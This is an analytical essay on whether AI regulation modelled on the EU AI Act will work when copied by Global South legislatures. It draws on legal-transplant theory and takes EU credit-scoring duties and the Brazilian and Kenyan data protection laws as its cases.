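# Will AI safety rules copied from the EU and US work in Global South legislatures?

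## Policy transfer and the ways it fails

In 2024 the European Union adopted the Artificial Intelligence Act, which sets stricter duties for AI systems that could do more harm. Legislators in Latin America, Asia and Africa are writing their own AI laws, and many borrow the Act's risk categories, its bans on certain uses, and its requirement that risky systems be assessed before they reach the public. Fewer borrow from the United States. Such provisions are meant to prevent harms like a credit-scoring system turning down sound borrowers because of where they live. It is an open question whether copied provisions still prevent those harms in countries with different courts, regulators and companies, and older theories about borrowed laws bear on it.

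When policymakers use a policy, law or institution from somewhere else to design their own, political scientists call it policy transfer. Lawyers call the movement of a rule or a whole body of law a legal transplant. As *Policy transfer in critical perspective* points out, researchers have mainly studied voluntary transfer between developed countries, so their conclusions need some care when the borrower is Kenya or Bangladesh.

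### What moves, and who moves it

In *Learning from abroad*, Dolowitz and Marsh (2000) define policy transfer as using knowledge of one political system's policies, institutions, ideas and administrative practices to develop those of another. This definition is broad enough to include both a parliament that translates a foreign statute and a minister who comes home from a study trip with one idea.

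When Dolowitz and Marsh first mapped the field in 1996, they listed six kinds of people and bodies that carry policies across borders: elected officials, political parties, civil servants, pressure groups, independent experts, and supranational institutions such as the EU. *What Have We Learned from Policy Transfer Research?* (Benson and Jordan, 2011) compares their article with later research, which added consultants, charities, think tanks and multinational companies. Governments can borrow goals, legal content, instruments, institutions, ideologies and attitudes. They can also draw negative lessons, by studying a foreign policy and deciding to avoid it. Two countries can therefore both "follow the EU" while taking quite different things, for example if one adopts its risk categories and the other copies its regulator.

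Transfer also comes in degrees. Copying means adopting a policy more or less whole, while emulation means keeping the idea behind it and redrafting the details. Combination means mixing parts of policies from several places, and inspiration means taking little more than the belief that something can be done. A loose adaptation can protect people better than a faithful copy if the copy relies on an inspectorate the borrowing country lacks.

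Dolowitz and Marsh chose the word "transfer" because the older term, "lesson drawing", suggested that officials borrow policies rationally and voluntarily. Some do, because they are unhappy with an existing policy, are uncertain, or want a respectable precedent for something they already mean to do. At the other extreme, a stronger government or an international body pushes a policy on a weaker government. Between these extremes, a lender can attach conditions to a loan, or a country can feel bound to follow its trading partners because its economy is tied to theirs. How voluntarily a country adopted a law matters later, because a legislature that adopted a rule to satisfy an outsider has less reason to pay for enforcing it.

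### Three routes to failure

Dolowitz and Marsh name three ways a transfer can go wrong. It can be uninformed, when the borrower knows too little about how the original works. It can be incomplete, when the borrower leaves out elements the original needed. It can be inappropriate, when the borrower ignores economic, political or institutional differences between the two places.

The labour lawyer Otto Kahn-Freund gave a British example of each in his lecture *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law* (1974), well before the labels existed. The Race Relations Act of 1968 copied American wording that prohibits discrimination on grounds of "national origins". Kahn-Freund observed that the phrase can mean something very different in a country with a long history of immigration. A drafter who had only the American text could not have known this, which is the danger of uninformed transfer. The British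 drafters may or may not have known it.

The other two come from Britain's Industrial Relations Act of 1971. The Act set up a register of trade unions that seems to owe something to Australia, where a union had to register to take full part in compulsory arbitration. Britain rejected compulsory arbitration, so its register lacked the incentive that made Australian unions join. This was an incomplete transfer, and Kahn-Freund thought its failure should have surprised nobody. The Act also adopted American rules that treat a collective agreement between employer and union as a contract. American agreements were formal written documents for a single plant, whereas British ones were stages in continuous bargaining and relied heavily on unwritten custom, so courts often had no contract-like text to read. This was an inappropriate transfer, because even a careful copy of the American rules would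 not have suited British agreements.

The three labels are handy, but they can be circular. In *The limitations of 'policy transfer' and 'lesson drawing' for public policy research*, Lodge and James (2003) doubted that policy transfer is a distinct kind of policy-making, and the doubt extends to its account of failure. If the only sign that a transfer was "incomplete" is that it failed, calling it incomplete doesn't explain the failure. The label is useful only if analysts can identify the missing part before they know the results.

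### Can a law move at all?

Lawyers have argued for fifty years over how closely a law is tied to its society, a tie that political scientists mostly take for granted. The legal historian Alan Watson published *Legal Transplants* in 1974, and Graziadei credits the book with making the movement of laws a major subject of comparative study. Watson held that rules move easily and always have. One of his examples is a set of rules on marital property that went from the Visigoths to the Iberian peninsula, from Spain to California, and from California to other western states, although these societies had little in common. Watson concluded that the tie between a law and its society is much looser than people suppose. He explained the borrowing by the habits of lawyers, who need an authority to cite and would rather take a solution from an existing legal system than invent one.

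Legrand (1997), in *The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'*, replied that Watson had tracked the wording of rules but missed their meaning. On Legrand's account, a rule consists of a text and the meaning its readers give it, and that meaning depends on the culture in which they learned to read law. This learning starts long before law school, so an English child is already becoming a common-law lawyer. When a text is copied into another culture, its new readers give it a different meaning. The same words then form a different rule, so the original rule has not been transplanted.

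Watson replied that he had never thought a borrowed rule stays the same, and that one rule works differently on different people even within a single country. This leaves much less to disagree about, and the remaining disagreement depends on what one wants to know. Watson told comparative lawyers to look at whether similar rules exist and to leave aside how they operate in society, but how a rule operates is what matters to someone whom a scoring system has wrongly refused a loan. Watson's history is therefore good evidence that AI statutes will spread, but it doesn't show that they will protect anybody. Legrand's thesis that every move changes a rule's meaning gives no way to separate the changes that matter from those that don't. A rule that makes builders wear helmets may take on many local meanings and still protect them from falling bricks. *Legal Irritants* (Teubner, 1998) raises a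 similar objection, that Legrand has to account for the many institutions that Western societies have borrowed from one another quickly and smoothly.

Kahn-Freund had already offered something more usable, a scale of how easily laws transfer. It runs from the carburettor, which a mechanic can move from one car to another, to the kidney, which a new body may reject. Rules on a shipowner's liability sit near the carburettor end, and rules on strikes and collective bargaining sit near the kidney end. Kahn-Freund pointed to the International Labour Organization, whose conventions set firm standards for protecting individual workers but ask governments to promote collective bargaining only by measures "appropriate to national conditions".

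Kahn-Freund thought that a rule's place on the scale depends mainly on politics. Montesquieu, the eighteenth-century French philosopher who thought it would be a great coincidence if one nation's laws suited another, had given most weight to climate, religion and ways of earning a living. Kahn-Freund argued that among industrial countries these factors had lost much of their force, while differences in the organisation of power had become more important. A borrower should ask how far the foreign rule owes its existence to a distribution of power that the borrower does not share. In the United States, for instance, an independent commission decides which union an employer must recognise. This is a policy decision, which a commission can take under a presidential constitution. The 1971 Act gave the same decision to a British court, where it fitted poorly because British ministers answer to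 Parliament for policy. Organised interests such as employers, unions, churches and consumer groups also matter.

He was talking mostly about rich countries. He conceded that Montesquieu could still have pointed to India, South East Asia and large parts of Africa, and that this reply would have "great force", though less every year. A legislature in those regions may have to deal with both kinds of difference at once.

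Teubner disliked the surgical metaphor because it allows only two outcomes, acceptance or rejection. He preferred to call a borrowed rule an irritant. His example was a 1993 EU directive that obliged Britain to treat a consumer contract term as unfair if, contrary to good faith, it tilted the contract heavily against the consumer. English judges had earlier dismissed a general duty of good faith as "unworkable in practice", while German judges and professors had spent most of a century building the concept into an elaborate system, with separate doctrines on matters such as duties to inform, abuse of rights and changed circumstances. Teubner offered as a prediction that British judges would keep the concept but develop it case by case instead of rebuilding the German system. They would set different expectations for landlord and tenant than for doctor and patient, and British contract law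 would itself change in the process. The mechanism is plausible, and it means that we can learn rather little from a bill's text about what a phrase like "high risk" will mean after local officials and judges have worked with it for ten years.

### Why look regulated?

The transplant dispute mostly assumes that the borrowing country wants the rule to do something, but Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) do not assume this in *Looking Like a State*. They use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for the habit of adopting an institution's form (what it looks like) without its function (what it does). The term comes from biology, where some animals survive by looking more dangerous than they are, as Pritchett and de Weijer (2012) explain in *Fragile States*.

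The Solomon Islands are the starkest case. After violent unrest in the early 2000s, a large foreign assistance mission built a state-of-the-art, multimillion-dollar jail and courthouse. The courthouse was used twice in its first year. The jail held a handful of inmates, magistrates rarely visited, and a backlog of 800 cases kept growing. Mozambique is a subtler case and probably closer to AI law. It rewrote its public finance laws and installed a modern information system, and it outscored every African country except South Africa and Mauritius on a framework that aid donors use. It averaged a B on the parts of that framework that measure laws and formal processes, but a C on the parts that measure what officials do with them. Ministry officials complained that the new system required management skills they did not have, and that nobody had asked them what they needed.

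A government gains from this because an organisation can earn legitimacy either by showing results, which is slow and may fail in public, or by pointing to a model that works elsewhere and that foreign experts call best practice. Donors tend to accept the second because they also have to report progress each year, and a new law or a training session is easy to count. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, in *Escaping Capability Traps Through Problem Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)*, add that once an organisation gets money and legitimacy without performing better, the pressure to improve goes away. An official can take part in this sincerely, believing that the statute is the first step and that the inspectors will follow.

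Pritchett and colleagues describe a second trap that accompanies it, premature load bearing, in which a new organisation fails because it is given tasks that are too complex for it too early. An AI regulator with a dozen staff and a duty to supervise every risky system in the country would be an example.

They object to copying only where the work consists of many separate judgments by people on the ground, as in teaching or deciding court cases. An effective, cheap vaccine, by contrast, should go to every country as soon as one exists. AI rules involve both kinds of work. A flat ban on one narrow use is fairly similar to the vaccine, while deciding whether a particular hiring system treats applicants fairly is much more like deciding a court case.

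### The Brussels effect

Governments can also have solid commercial reasons to copy Europe in particular. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, and *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) describes two forms of it. The effect is de facto when companies adopt the EU standard for all their customers because running one product is cheaper than running two, and de jure when governments use EU law as a template for their own. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, spread in both ways. Apple and Google adopted its standards in their global operations, and Brazil's 2020 data protection law drew on it.

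The de facto form works only if the EU market is too large for a company to abandon, the EU has the capacity and will to set strict rules, and the company finds it hard or expensive to split its European product from the rest. Crum doubts that AI meets these conditions as well as personal data did, because the dangers of AI are less settled, the market may not end up dominated by a few large companies, and much of the AI Act is procedural and open-ended. He expects something nearer to "experimentalist governance", in which regulators in many places, including the EU, watch each other and copy selectively. Writing a year after the Act entered into force, he said it was too early to measure the effect.

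For a country outside Europe, the two forms differ in who checks compliance. Under the de facto form, a company applies EU standards everywhere, European authorities do the checking, and people in Lima or Nairobi benefit as a by-product. That benefit depends on the company's European business. No European regulator oversees a lender in Lima that builds a scoring system for Peruvian customers, so the system goes unchecked unless Peruvian law covers it. The de jure form can fill that gap, but only if the copying country has its own means of checking.

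### Which Global South?

"Global South" here means the countries of Africa, Latin America and developing Asia. These countries differ greatly, above all in state capacity. Pritchett and colleagues estimated how long each country would need to reach Singapore's level of capacity at its own historical pace. They scaled each index so that Somalia scored 1 and Singapore 10. On one of them, the World Bank's index of government effectiveness, Myanmar scored 2.5 in 2008. It had gained at most 1.5 points in the sixty years since independence, or 0.025 a year. At that rate, the remaining 7.5 points would take 300 years. Averaged over three indices, the estimates are 123 years for Pakistan, 198 for Nigeria, 411 for Bolivia and 1,768 for Haiti.

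These figures illustrate well how slow progress is, but they are a poor way to rank countries. The method divides today's level by the years since independence, which makes countries that became independent early, including most of Latin America, look slower. On the World Bank index, Bolivia comes out at 357 years and Nigeria at 111. Yet working backwards from those figures, with independence in 1825 and 1960, shows that Bolivia's government scored slightly higher than Nigeria's in 2008.

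Other data in the same paper don't follow the North–South divide. Kenya and Ghana were among the thirty or so countries with the worst scores for corruption, but so were Greece and Bulgaria, both EU members, while Brazil, India and Vietnam were not. Capacity also varies within countries. India ranks in the upper tier of developing countries, yet researchers who surveyed rural schools in several Indian states found 48 percent of teachers absent in 1996 and the same share in 2008, after a large national programme of spending and training.

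The organisation of power, Kahn-Freund's criterion, also differs between countries. Brazil is a federal democracy with a president, India a federal democracy with a parliamentary government, and Vietnam a one-party state. The same clause about an independent regulator would operate under three different constitutions, so its success or failure in one country is weak evidence of how it would work in another.

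### Five links

A test of copied rules needs to work in all these countries, consider more than the wording of the law, and find faults before they cause harm. One simple test is to treat a safety duty as a chain of five links and check whether each is present. A rule on AI credit scoring serves as an example.

1. There must be a trigger, the facts that bring the rule into play. If the law covers only "high-risk" systems and nobody has said whether credit scoring is one, lenders can assume it is not.
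2. There must be a duty definite enough to breach, such as testing the system for errors against particular groups. "Use AI responsibly" is not one.
3. Somebody must be bound by it, and within reach of the country's courts. The bank that uses the system may be local while the firm that built it is abroad.
4. Somebody must be able to check, which takes legal power to see the system and also staff, money and skill.
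5. A breach must have a consequence that costs more than compliance.

The British dismissal law of 1971 shows how the chain can reveal where a copy differs from its original. Parliament took protection against unfair dismissal from Germany, keeping the trigger, the duty and the bound party, with tribunals to check compliance, but it weakened the consequence. A German court would normally keep the worker in the job. A British tribunal could only recommend that the employer take the worker back and, if the employer refused, raise the compensation up to a fixed maximum. An employer willing to pay could therefore dismiss anyone. Kahn-Freund attributed this to an old doctrine of English law that courts do not force people to carry out contracts of employment, so anyone who compared the two statutes in 1971 could have seen that the consequence was the weak link.

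A borrowed provision keeps its safety function if the five links hold and the people it binds act differently as a result. For example, a lender tests its system, withdraws it, or is penalised for doing neither. The form need not match the original. Pritchett and colleagues illustrate this with Dutch schools, which get good results from a system far more decentralised than those of most rich countries. A provision is hollow if a link is missing and the people it binds can carry on as before, however closely the text follows the European one.

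Distortion is in some ways a worse failure, because the chain works but serves another purpose. In the 1971 Act, Parliament borrowed the American idea of an "unfair" labour practice. American courts could restrain such practices by injunction whether an employer or a union was discriminating, but the British version allowed these injunctions only against unions. An AI law could be distorted in the same way if, for example, officials used a duty to prevent harmful content mainly against the government's critics.

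Two things make it hard to judge whether a copied law works. If the law has only just come into force, or its regulator does not exist yet, the government may still supply what is missing, so calling the law "hollow" is a forecast. Companies may also behave well for reasons other than the local law. If a multinational tests its systems in Nairobi because of EU rules, a Kenyan company that sells nothing in Europe provides better evidence of whether Kenya's law works.

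## What the EU's high-risk rules depend on

The EU AI Act relies on many bodies, documents and older laws that another country does not acquire by copying the Act's articles. The easiest way to see them is to follow one system through the whole procedure, such as a bank's credit-scoring software, which goes through almost every step.

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans practices at the highest level. The European Commission, the EU's executive, lists nine of these on its *AI Act* page, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and apps that make fake nude images of real people. Companies may sell and use high-risk systems, such as safety components in transport and software that sorts job applications, only if the systems meet strict requirements. A third group carries only transparency duties, such as telling people when they are talking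 to a chatbot. The Act places almost no requirements on other systems. General-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and end up inside many products, have separate rules that the Commission enforces itself.

### Why credit scoring is on the list

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses that people are most likely to meet in daily life. Point 5(b) covers AI systems meant to judge a person's creditworthiness or give them a credit score (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). It does not cover loans to companies or software that detects financial fraud. According to the Act's preamble (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute), credit scoring is high-risk because a score can decide whether somebody gets a loan, a flat or a phone contract, and can continue old patterns of discrimination.

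William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that a system on the list can be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural task or improves work a human has already finished. Systems that profile individuals can't be exempt, and credit scoring nearly always involves profiling. Banks still wanted to know which systems counted as high-risk, and the Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), with about four pages on credit scoring, came out on 19 May. A country that copies the annex also needs somebody to write such guidelines.

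### What the developer must do

The Act divides obligations between the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that buys its credit-scoring software is a deployer, while a bank that builds its own is both provider and deployer.

The provider has the heavier duties. Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), it must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. It must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, test the system against metrics it chose in advance, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Its training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and suited to the place where the system will operate. A model trained on salaried borrowers in Frankfurt could easily misjudge a market trader who has no payslips,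 and this requirement should prevent that. The provider must also write technical documentation before the system goes on sale, build in automatic logging, and design the system so that a person can understand its limits and override it.

A country that copies the EU's rules on testing for discrimination can easily miss that they depend on a data protection law and a regulator that enforces it. To find out whether a system turns down one ethnic group more often than others, a provider may need to know applicants' ethnicity, but EU data protection law normally forbids it to process such data. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, keeps a narrow exception. The provider may use the data only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. It must keep the data secure and away from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the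 bias. Without that law and regulator, a lender could collect ethnicity data in the name of bias testing and nobody would make it delete them.

The Act sets no numerical thresholds for these duties. It requires "appropriate" accuracy and "sufficiently representative" data, terms too vague for an engineer to test against. Technical documents called harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it asks Europe's standards bodies for a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider who follows the standard is then legally presumed to have met the requirements it covers. A parliament elsewhere that copies the article on data will have no testable definition of "sufficiently representative" unless it also adopts the European standard or has somebody write another.

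### What the bank must do

The bank has to follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people with real authority to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses the system. Before first use, it must also write a fundamental rights impact assessment that sets out which people the system will affect, how it could harm them, and what the bank will do if that happens. Lenders have this duty even though most private companies are exempt. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, has to supply a questionnaire for the assessment, and the bank can reuse parts of the impact assessment that data protection law already requires. A rejected applicant can ask the bank to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

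European banks already face stringent rules on the models they use, as DLA Piper points out, and the Act builds on those rules. A bank that follows EU law on internal governance satisfies most of the Act's requirement for a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping. The drafters could assume that a bank was regulated and had a compliance department. A copy of the Act would require a lending app with six employees, which has no such department, to create one.

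A bank that substantially modifies a vendor's high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original vendor then has to hand over documentation, disclose known failures and give technical access for testing. In the Omnibus, the European Union added a fine for vendors that refuse. The vendor's cooperation matters wherever local banks adapt foreign software, because a bank can't document a model whose maker won't explain it.

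### Who checks

The Act requires a credit-scoring system to undergo a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on sale. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the provider carries out this check itself, so no outside inspector approves the system before a bank uses it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring match the documentation. It then signs a declaration and registers the system in an EU database that the Commission runs.

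Independent assessors, called notified bodies, check some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. The Commission can extend outside assessment to credit scoring, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether the assessors have the capacity for more. A country that wants independent checks on its lenders' credit scoring from the start would therefore have to require more than the European text does, and find the assessors.

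Because providers assess their own compliance, the protection depends heavily on later checks by a market surveillance authority. Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that this authority can request documents, evaluate a system already on the market and impose fines. It can also see the training data and order a company to withdraw a system. For a bank's credit scoring, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor, which already inspects the bank. If a vendor sold a scoring tool built on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise the vendor and the national supervisor would still supervise the bank.

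A provider that breaches its duties, or a bank that misuses the system, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and mid-sized ones. The list of breaches that carry this fine leaves out the fundamental rights impact assessment, so each EU state has to set its own penalty for a bank that skips it. A country that copies the list will have the same gap in its own law. Companies can contest fines in court, so the rules also depend on judges who can follow an argument about a statistical model.

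Finally, the Act depends on vendors staying in the EU market. A vendor outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it whom the authorities can reach, and must pay for the testing and paperwork. Vendors will do this if European customers are worth the trouble, and the Brussels effect depends on the same condition. If a small country made the same demands, vendors might ignore them or leave.

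### How much of this exists in Europe

EU states had until 2 August 2025 to designate a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves independent assessors. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reported that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. By 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine of the 27 states that had designated both authorities, twelve that had made partial progress and six that had designated neither. Three of the nine (Italy, Slovenia and Finland) acted through laws that took effect after the deadline, so at most six states can have met it. Germany and France were among the twelve. The count is nearly six months old, and some laws that were pending then have probably passed since. Poland's had just cleared the lower house.

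Credit scoring is better placed than these figures suggest, because the Act assigns its oversight to financial supervisors, which every state already has. All 27 states have also named the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality and data protection authorities. Under the Omnibus, however, those bodies request a company's AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority. Where a state hasn't appointed one, they may be unable to get the documents unless another law lets them ask the company directly. Naming an authority is also easier than giving it the adequate staff, money and equipment the Act requires, which the count of designations doesn't measure.

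The standards are in worse shape. The Commission requested them in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, then moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a timetable published by the Council of the EU. In October 2025 the standards bodies resorted to an "exceptional and temporary measure", announced in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If a draft did well in consultation, they would skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version.

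The first standard, on quality management systems, came out in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Others on risk management, cybersecurity and logging are still to come. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists 14 October as the date the first standard took legal effect. Banks already largely meet the quality management requirement through banking law, so a bank that builds its own scoring system gains little from the standard and still lacks an agreed measure of how representative its data should be.

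### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission warned that delays in designating authorities and assessment bodies could put the start of key provisions at risk, and proposed amending the Act. The European Parliament approved the amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties on credit scoring were due to apply. Its preamble gives late standards and delays in designating authorities as the reasons for postponing those duties. The main dates for AI systems are now as follows.

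| Applies from | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, for example on chatbots and AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III, including credit scoring (previously 2 August 2026) |
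| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts (previously 2 August 2027) |

So the main change in August 2026 was the start of the transparency duties, which COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reminds companies not to overlook. The Omnibus itself did not postpone the articles on conformity assessment, registration and the right to an explanation, so on paper they have applied since August. But they concern high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems does not apply until December 2027. If a bank's credit-scoring software turns down an applicant in Madrid today, the applicant probably can't use any of these articles and has to rely on older law such as data protection.

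Many systems will stay outside the high-risk rules even after they start to apply in December 2027, because the rules do not cover a system already on the market before that date until somebody significantly changes its design. A vendor that first sells a scoring model in November 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements. The original Act contained this exemption too, but the later start date exempts another sixteen months' worth of systems. Lenders retrain their models fairly often, so how long those models stay exempt will depend largely on whether retraining on new data counts as a significant design change.

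### Copying ahead of the evidence

Countries that copy the high-risk duties are therefore copying rules that no European authority has enforced. Nobody yet knows whether the duties make lending fairer, or how often a provider's self-assessment misses a bad system. This is an unusual case of uninformed transfer, because Europe lacks the information too.

The Act relies on self-assessment, harmonised standards and market surveillance, which Europe had already used for many years to regulate products such as toys and lifts. The Future of Life Institute calls market surveillance a "well-established concept" in EU law. This history is decent evidence that European states can run such a system, but weaker evidence that the system will work for credit scoring. An inspector can test in a laboratory whether a toy breaks, but the harm from an unfair scoring model is spread in small amounts across thousands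 of applications, and most of the decisions look reasonable individually.

Defenders of the Act reply that Europe changed the dates but kept the duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release makes this point, and the amended text mostly supports it. Credit scoring is still on the list, the core requirements on risk management, data, documentation and human oversight are largely intact, and legislators added a ban. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates and wanted deeper cuts, but also considers the changes "more cosmetic than real". Legislators did loosen some rules. Companies now have to support their staff's AI literacy rather than ensure it, machinery has moved to its own regulation, and mid-sized firms get simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines. These changes leave a large bank's duties on credit scoring much as they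 were.

The reply is enough to refute the claim that Europe has given up on its own model, but it can't supply the missing record. A legislature copying the Act should worry more about the reasons for the delay than about the delay itself. The EU allowed two years between the Act's entry into force and the first high-risk duties, and it still wasn't ready, despite having established standards bodies, experienced bank supervisors and a long history of product regulation. A bill that brings the same duties into force within a year, before anyone has written a standard or hired an inspector, would require a poorer country to do the work faster. It would be wiser to base the start date on when the standards and staff are likely to be ready.

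European authorities are very unlikely to bring their first cases under the high-risk rules before 2028. Legislatures that vote before then will have to look for evidence in older laws that countries copied from abroad and have already tried to enforce.

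## How earlier copied laws fared

The broadest evidence on copied law concerns whole legal systems transplanted from one country to another, mostly in the nineteenth century. Data protection statutes modelled on Europe's are closer to AI law, and they have now been enforced for several years. Copies of a German social media law show what can happen when a government adopts a foreign rule for its own reasons.

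### The transplant effect

Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2003), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, asked whether the way a country first received its law affects how well its legal institutions work generations later. They studied 49 non-socialist countries. Ten, including England, France, Germany and the United States, had developed their legal systems largely at home. The other 39 had taken theirs from abroad.

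A country among these 39 counted as "receptive" if it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions, or if its people already knew the law's basic principles. Japan qualified because its drafters adapted what they borrowed, starting with French law, switching to German law, and leaving room for local custom. Australia qualified because its English settlers already knew the English law they brought with them. Eleven countries met at least one of the two conditions.

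Colombia met neither condition. It copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly but dropped the rule that the state must approve new corporations, apparently without considering what the rule was for. Late in the nineteenth century it revised the code on a Chilean model and made state approval compulsory, just when most other countries had relaxed that requirement. Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Peru are also among the 28 countries classed as "unreceptive".

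The theory behind this split is that a law works only if people use it. When people understand a law and it fits their affairs, they take disputes to court and press for better courts, and judges learn to develop the rules. If the law makes little sense to them, they settle disputes outside court, and nobody has much reason to improve legal institutions.

To test this, Berkowitz and colleagues combined five ratings from 1980–95 into an index they called legality. The ratings covered the efficiency of the judiciary, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks of expropriation and broken contracts. Scores ran from about 8.5 to 21.9. Unreceptive countries scored 3.0 points lower than the rest, after adjustment for legal family and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. That gap is 70 percent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the countries' scores vary. Receptive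 countries did as well as those that had made their own law. Having French rather than English law, which earlier research had treated as a serious handicap, was associated with a score 2.1 points lower.

The study also compared the statutes themselves, which is the most relevant comparison for anyone reading an AI bill. The unreceptive countries' statutes protected investors about as well as those of other countries. They averaged 2.6 on an index of creditors' rights, against 2.0 for the countries that had developed their own law, and the difference was not statistically significant. Someone who read only the statutes could not have told which countries had weak courts.

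The effect of borrowing is hard to separate from the general advantages of being rich, because only four of the 28 unreceptive countries belonged to the OECD, compared with 18 of the other 21. Settlers in Australia and Canada also brought much more than familiarity with English law. Classifying the countries required judgement, but recoding several doubtful cases changed the result little, and using ratings from 1997–98 made the effect somewhat larger.

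A country labeled unreceptive can still develop a capable state. Singapore has that label, and Pritchett and colleagues used its state capacity as the top of their scale. Kenya and Peru are also labeled unreceptive, so the label can't predict which of them will handle an AI law better. A single new statute also leaves more room for choice than a colonial legal code did. Berkowitz and colleagues suggest that a borrower should either take law from a country with a similar legal heritage or spend heavily on information and training before adopting it.

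### Copies of the GDPR

Brazil passed its data protection law, the LGPD, in August 2018, three months after the GDPR took effect. The law came into force in 2020, and the government set up the regulator, the ANPD, the same year, according to the law firm Lefosse (2026). The ANPD imposed its first fine in 2023, five years after the law passed, on Telekall, a small company that sold lists of WhatsApp contacts for political campaigns. The fine was R$14,400, about $2,700, according to Compliance Week's *Brazil's National Data Protection Authority* (2026).

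For almost five years the ANPD mostly issued guidance and warnings because it had little capacity to do more. TozziniFreire's *Progress on ANPD’s enforcement agenda over eight years of LGPD* (2026) recounts that it began as a body linked to the executive, with a limited administrative structure. Judged by its first five years, the LGPD was close to hollow. It had a trigger, definite duties and companies within reach, but the authority responsible for checking compliance could do little of it.

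Brazil then strengthened its weak data regulator, the ANPD. A law of February 2026 gave it autonomy over its decisions and finances, and it now has a permanent staff of 200 specialists recruited by public examination. It has also taken on bigger cases. In 2025 it ordered Tools for Humanity, the company behind the Worldcoin project, to stop offering Brazilians cryptocurrency for scans of their irises, and threatened to fine the company R$50,000 for each day it disobeyed.

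In June 2026 it opened proceedings against Claro, a telecoms company with more than 75 million subscribers, for giving the credit bureau Serasa more than a hundred pieces of information about each customer. The fine could reach R$50 million per infraction. This is the closest of these cases to AI credit scoring, since Serasa supplies scores to nearly every major Brazilian bank and retailer.

Compliance is still patchy. In July 2026 the ANPD finished checking whether 56 public bodies and companies had appointed a data protection officer and given people a way to contact that officer, which are among the simplest duties in the law. Twenty-seven had complied, eight still had something to fix, and 21 did not reply. The ANPD chose its targets partly from an audit that had already found officers missing, so compliance nationwide is probably better. Since March 2026 the ANPD has also had to enforce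 a child protection law, and it could triple its staff to do so, according to MLex's *Brazil's ANPD could triple staff in focus on online child protection*.

Kenya moved faster, passing its Data Protection Act in November 2019 and opening the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner in 2020. Over the next five years the office registered 7,223 organisations that handle personal data, received 6,817 complaints and resolved 6,516 of them, according to Gichana (2025), in *Kenya’s Plan to Tighten Data Protection Compliance Unveiled in ODPC’s 2025–2029 Strategy*. Capital Business' *ODPC issues 184 compensation orders to data protection complainants* (2026) also reports 357 formal determinations, 134 enforcement notices, 20 penalty notices and eight regional offices.

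With one of those penalties, the commissioner applied a European idea to a local problem. Mulla Pride, which ran two mobile lending apps, obtained people's names and contact details from third parties and used them to send threatening messages. The commissioner fined it KSh 2,975,000, according to Switch TV's *ODPC Issues 3 Penalty Notices Amounting to KSH 9M*.

The 184 compensation orders may matter more than the fines. Under the GDPR, a person who wants compensation normally has to sue, whereas the Kenyan commissioner can order a company to pay. This gives even people who can't afford a lawyer a reason to complain. Berkowitz and colleagues thought a transplanted law needs this sort of demand for law, and Kenya created it by departing from the European model.

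Kenya's penalties are its weak point. The law caps fines at KSh 5 million (about $39,000), and the average fine in 2024 was around KSh 522,000 ($4,000), according to TechTrendsKE's *Kenya Data Protection Crackdown*, which asks whether enforcement is becoming a "symbolic exercise". Such fines may hurt a small lending app, but a multinational would hardly notice them. The complaint figures also need some caution, because only about one in eighteen resolved complaints seems to have ended in a formal determination, and the totals measure the office's workload, not whether lenders behave better.

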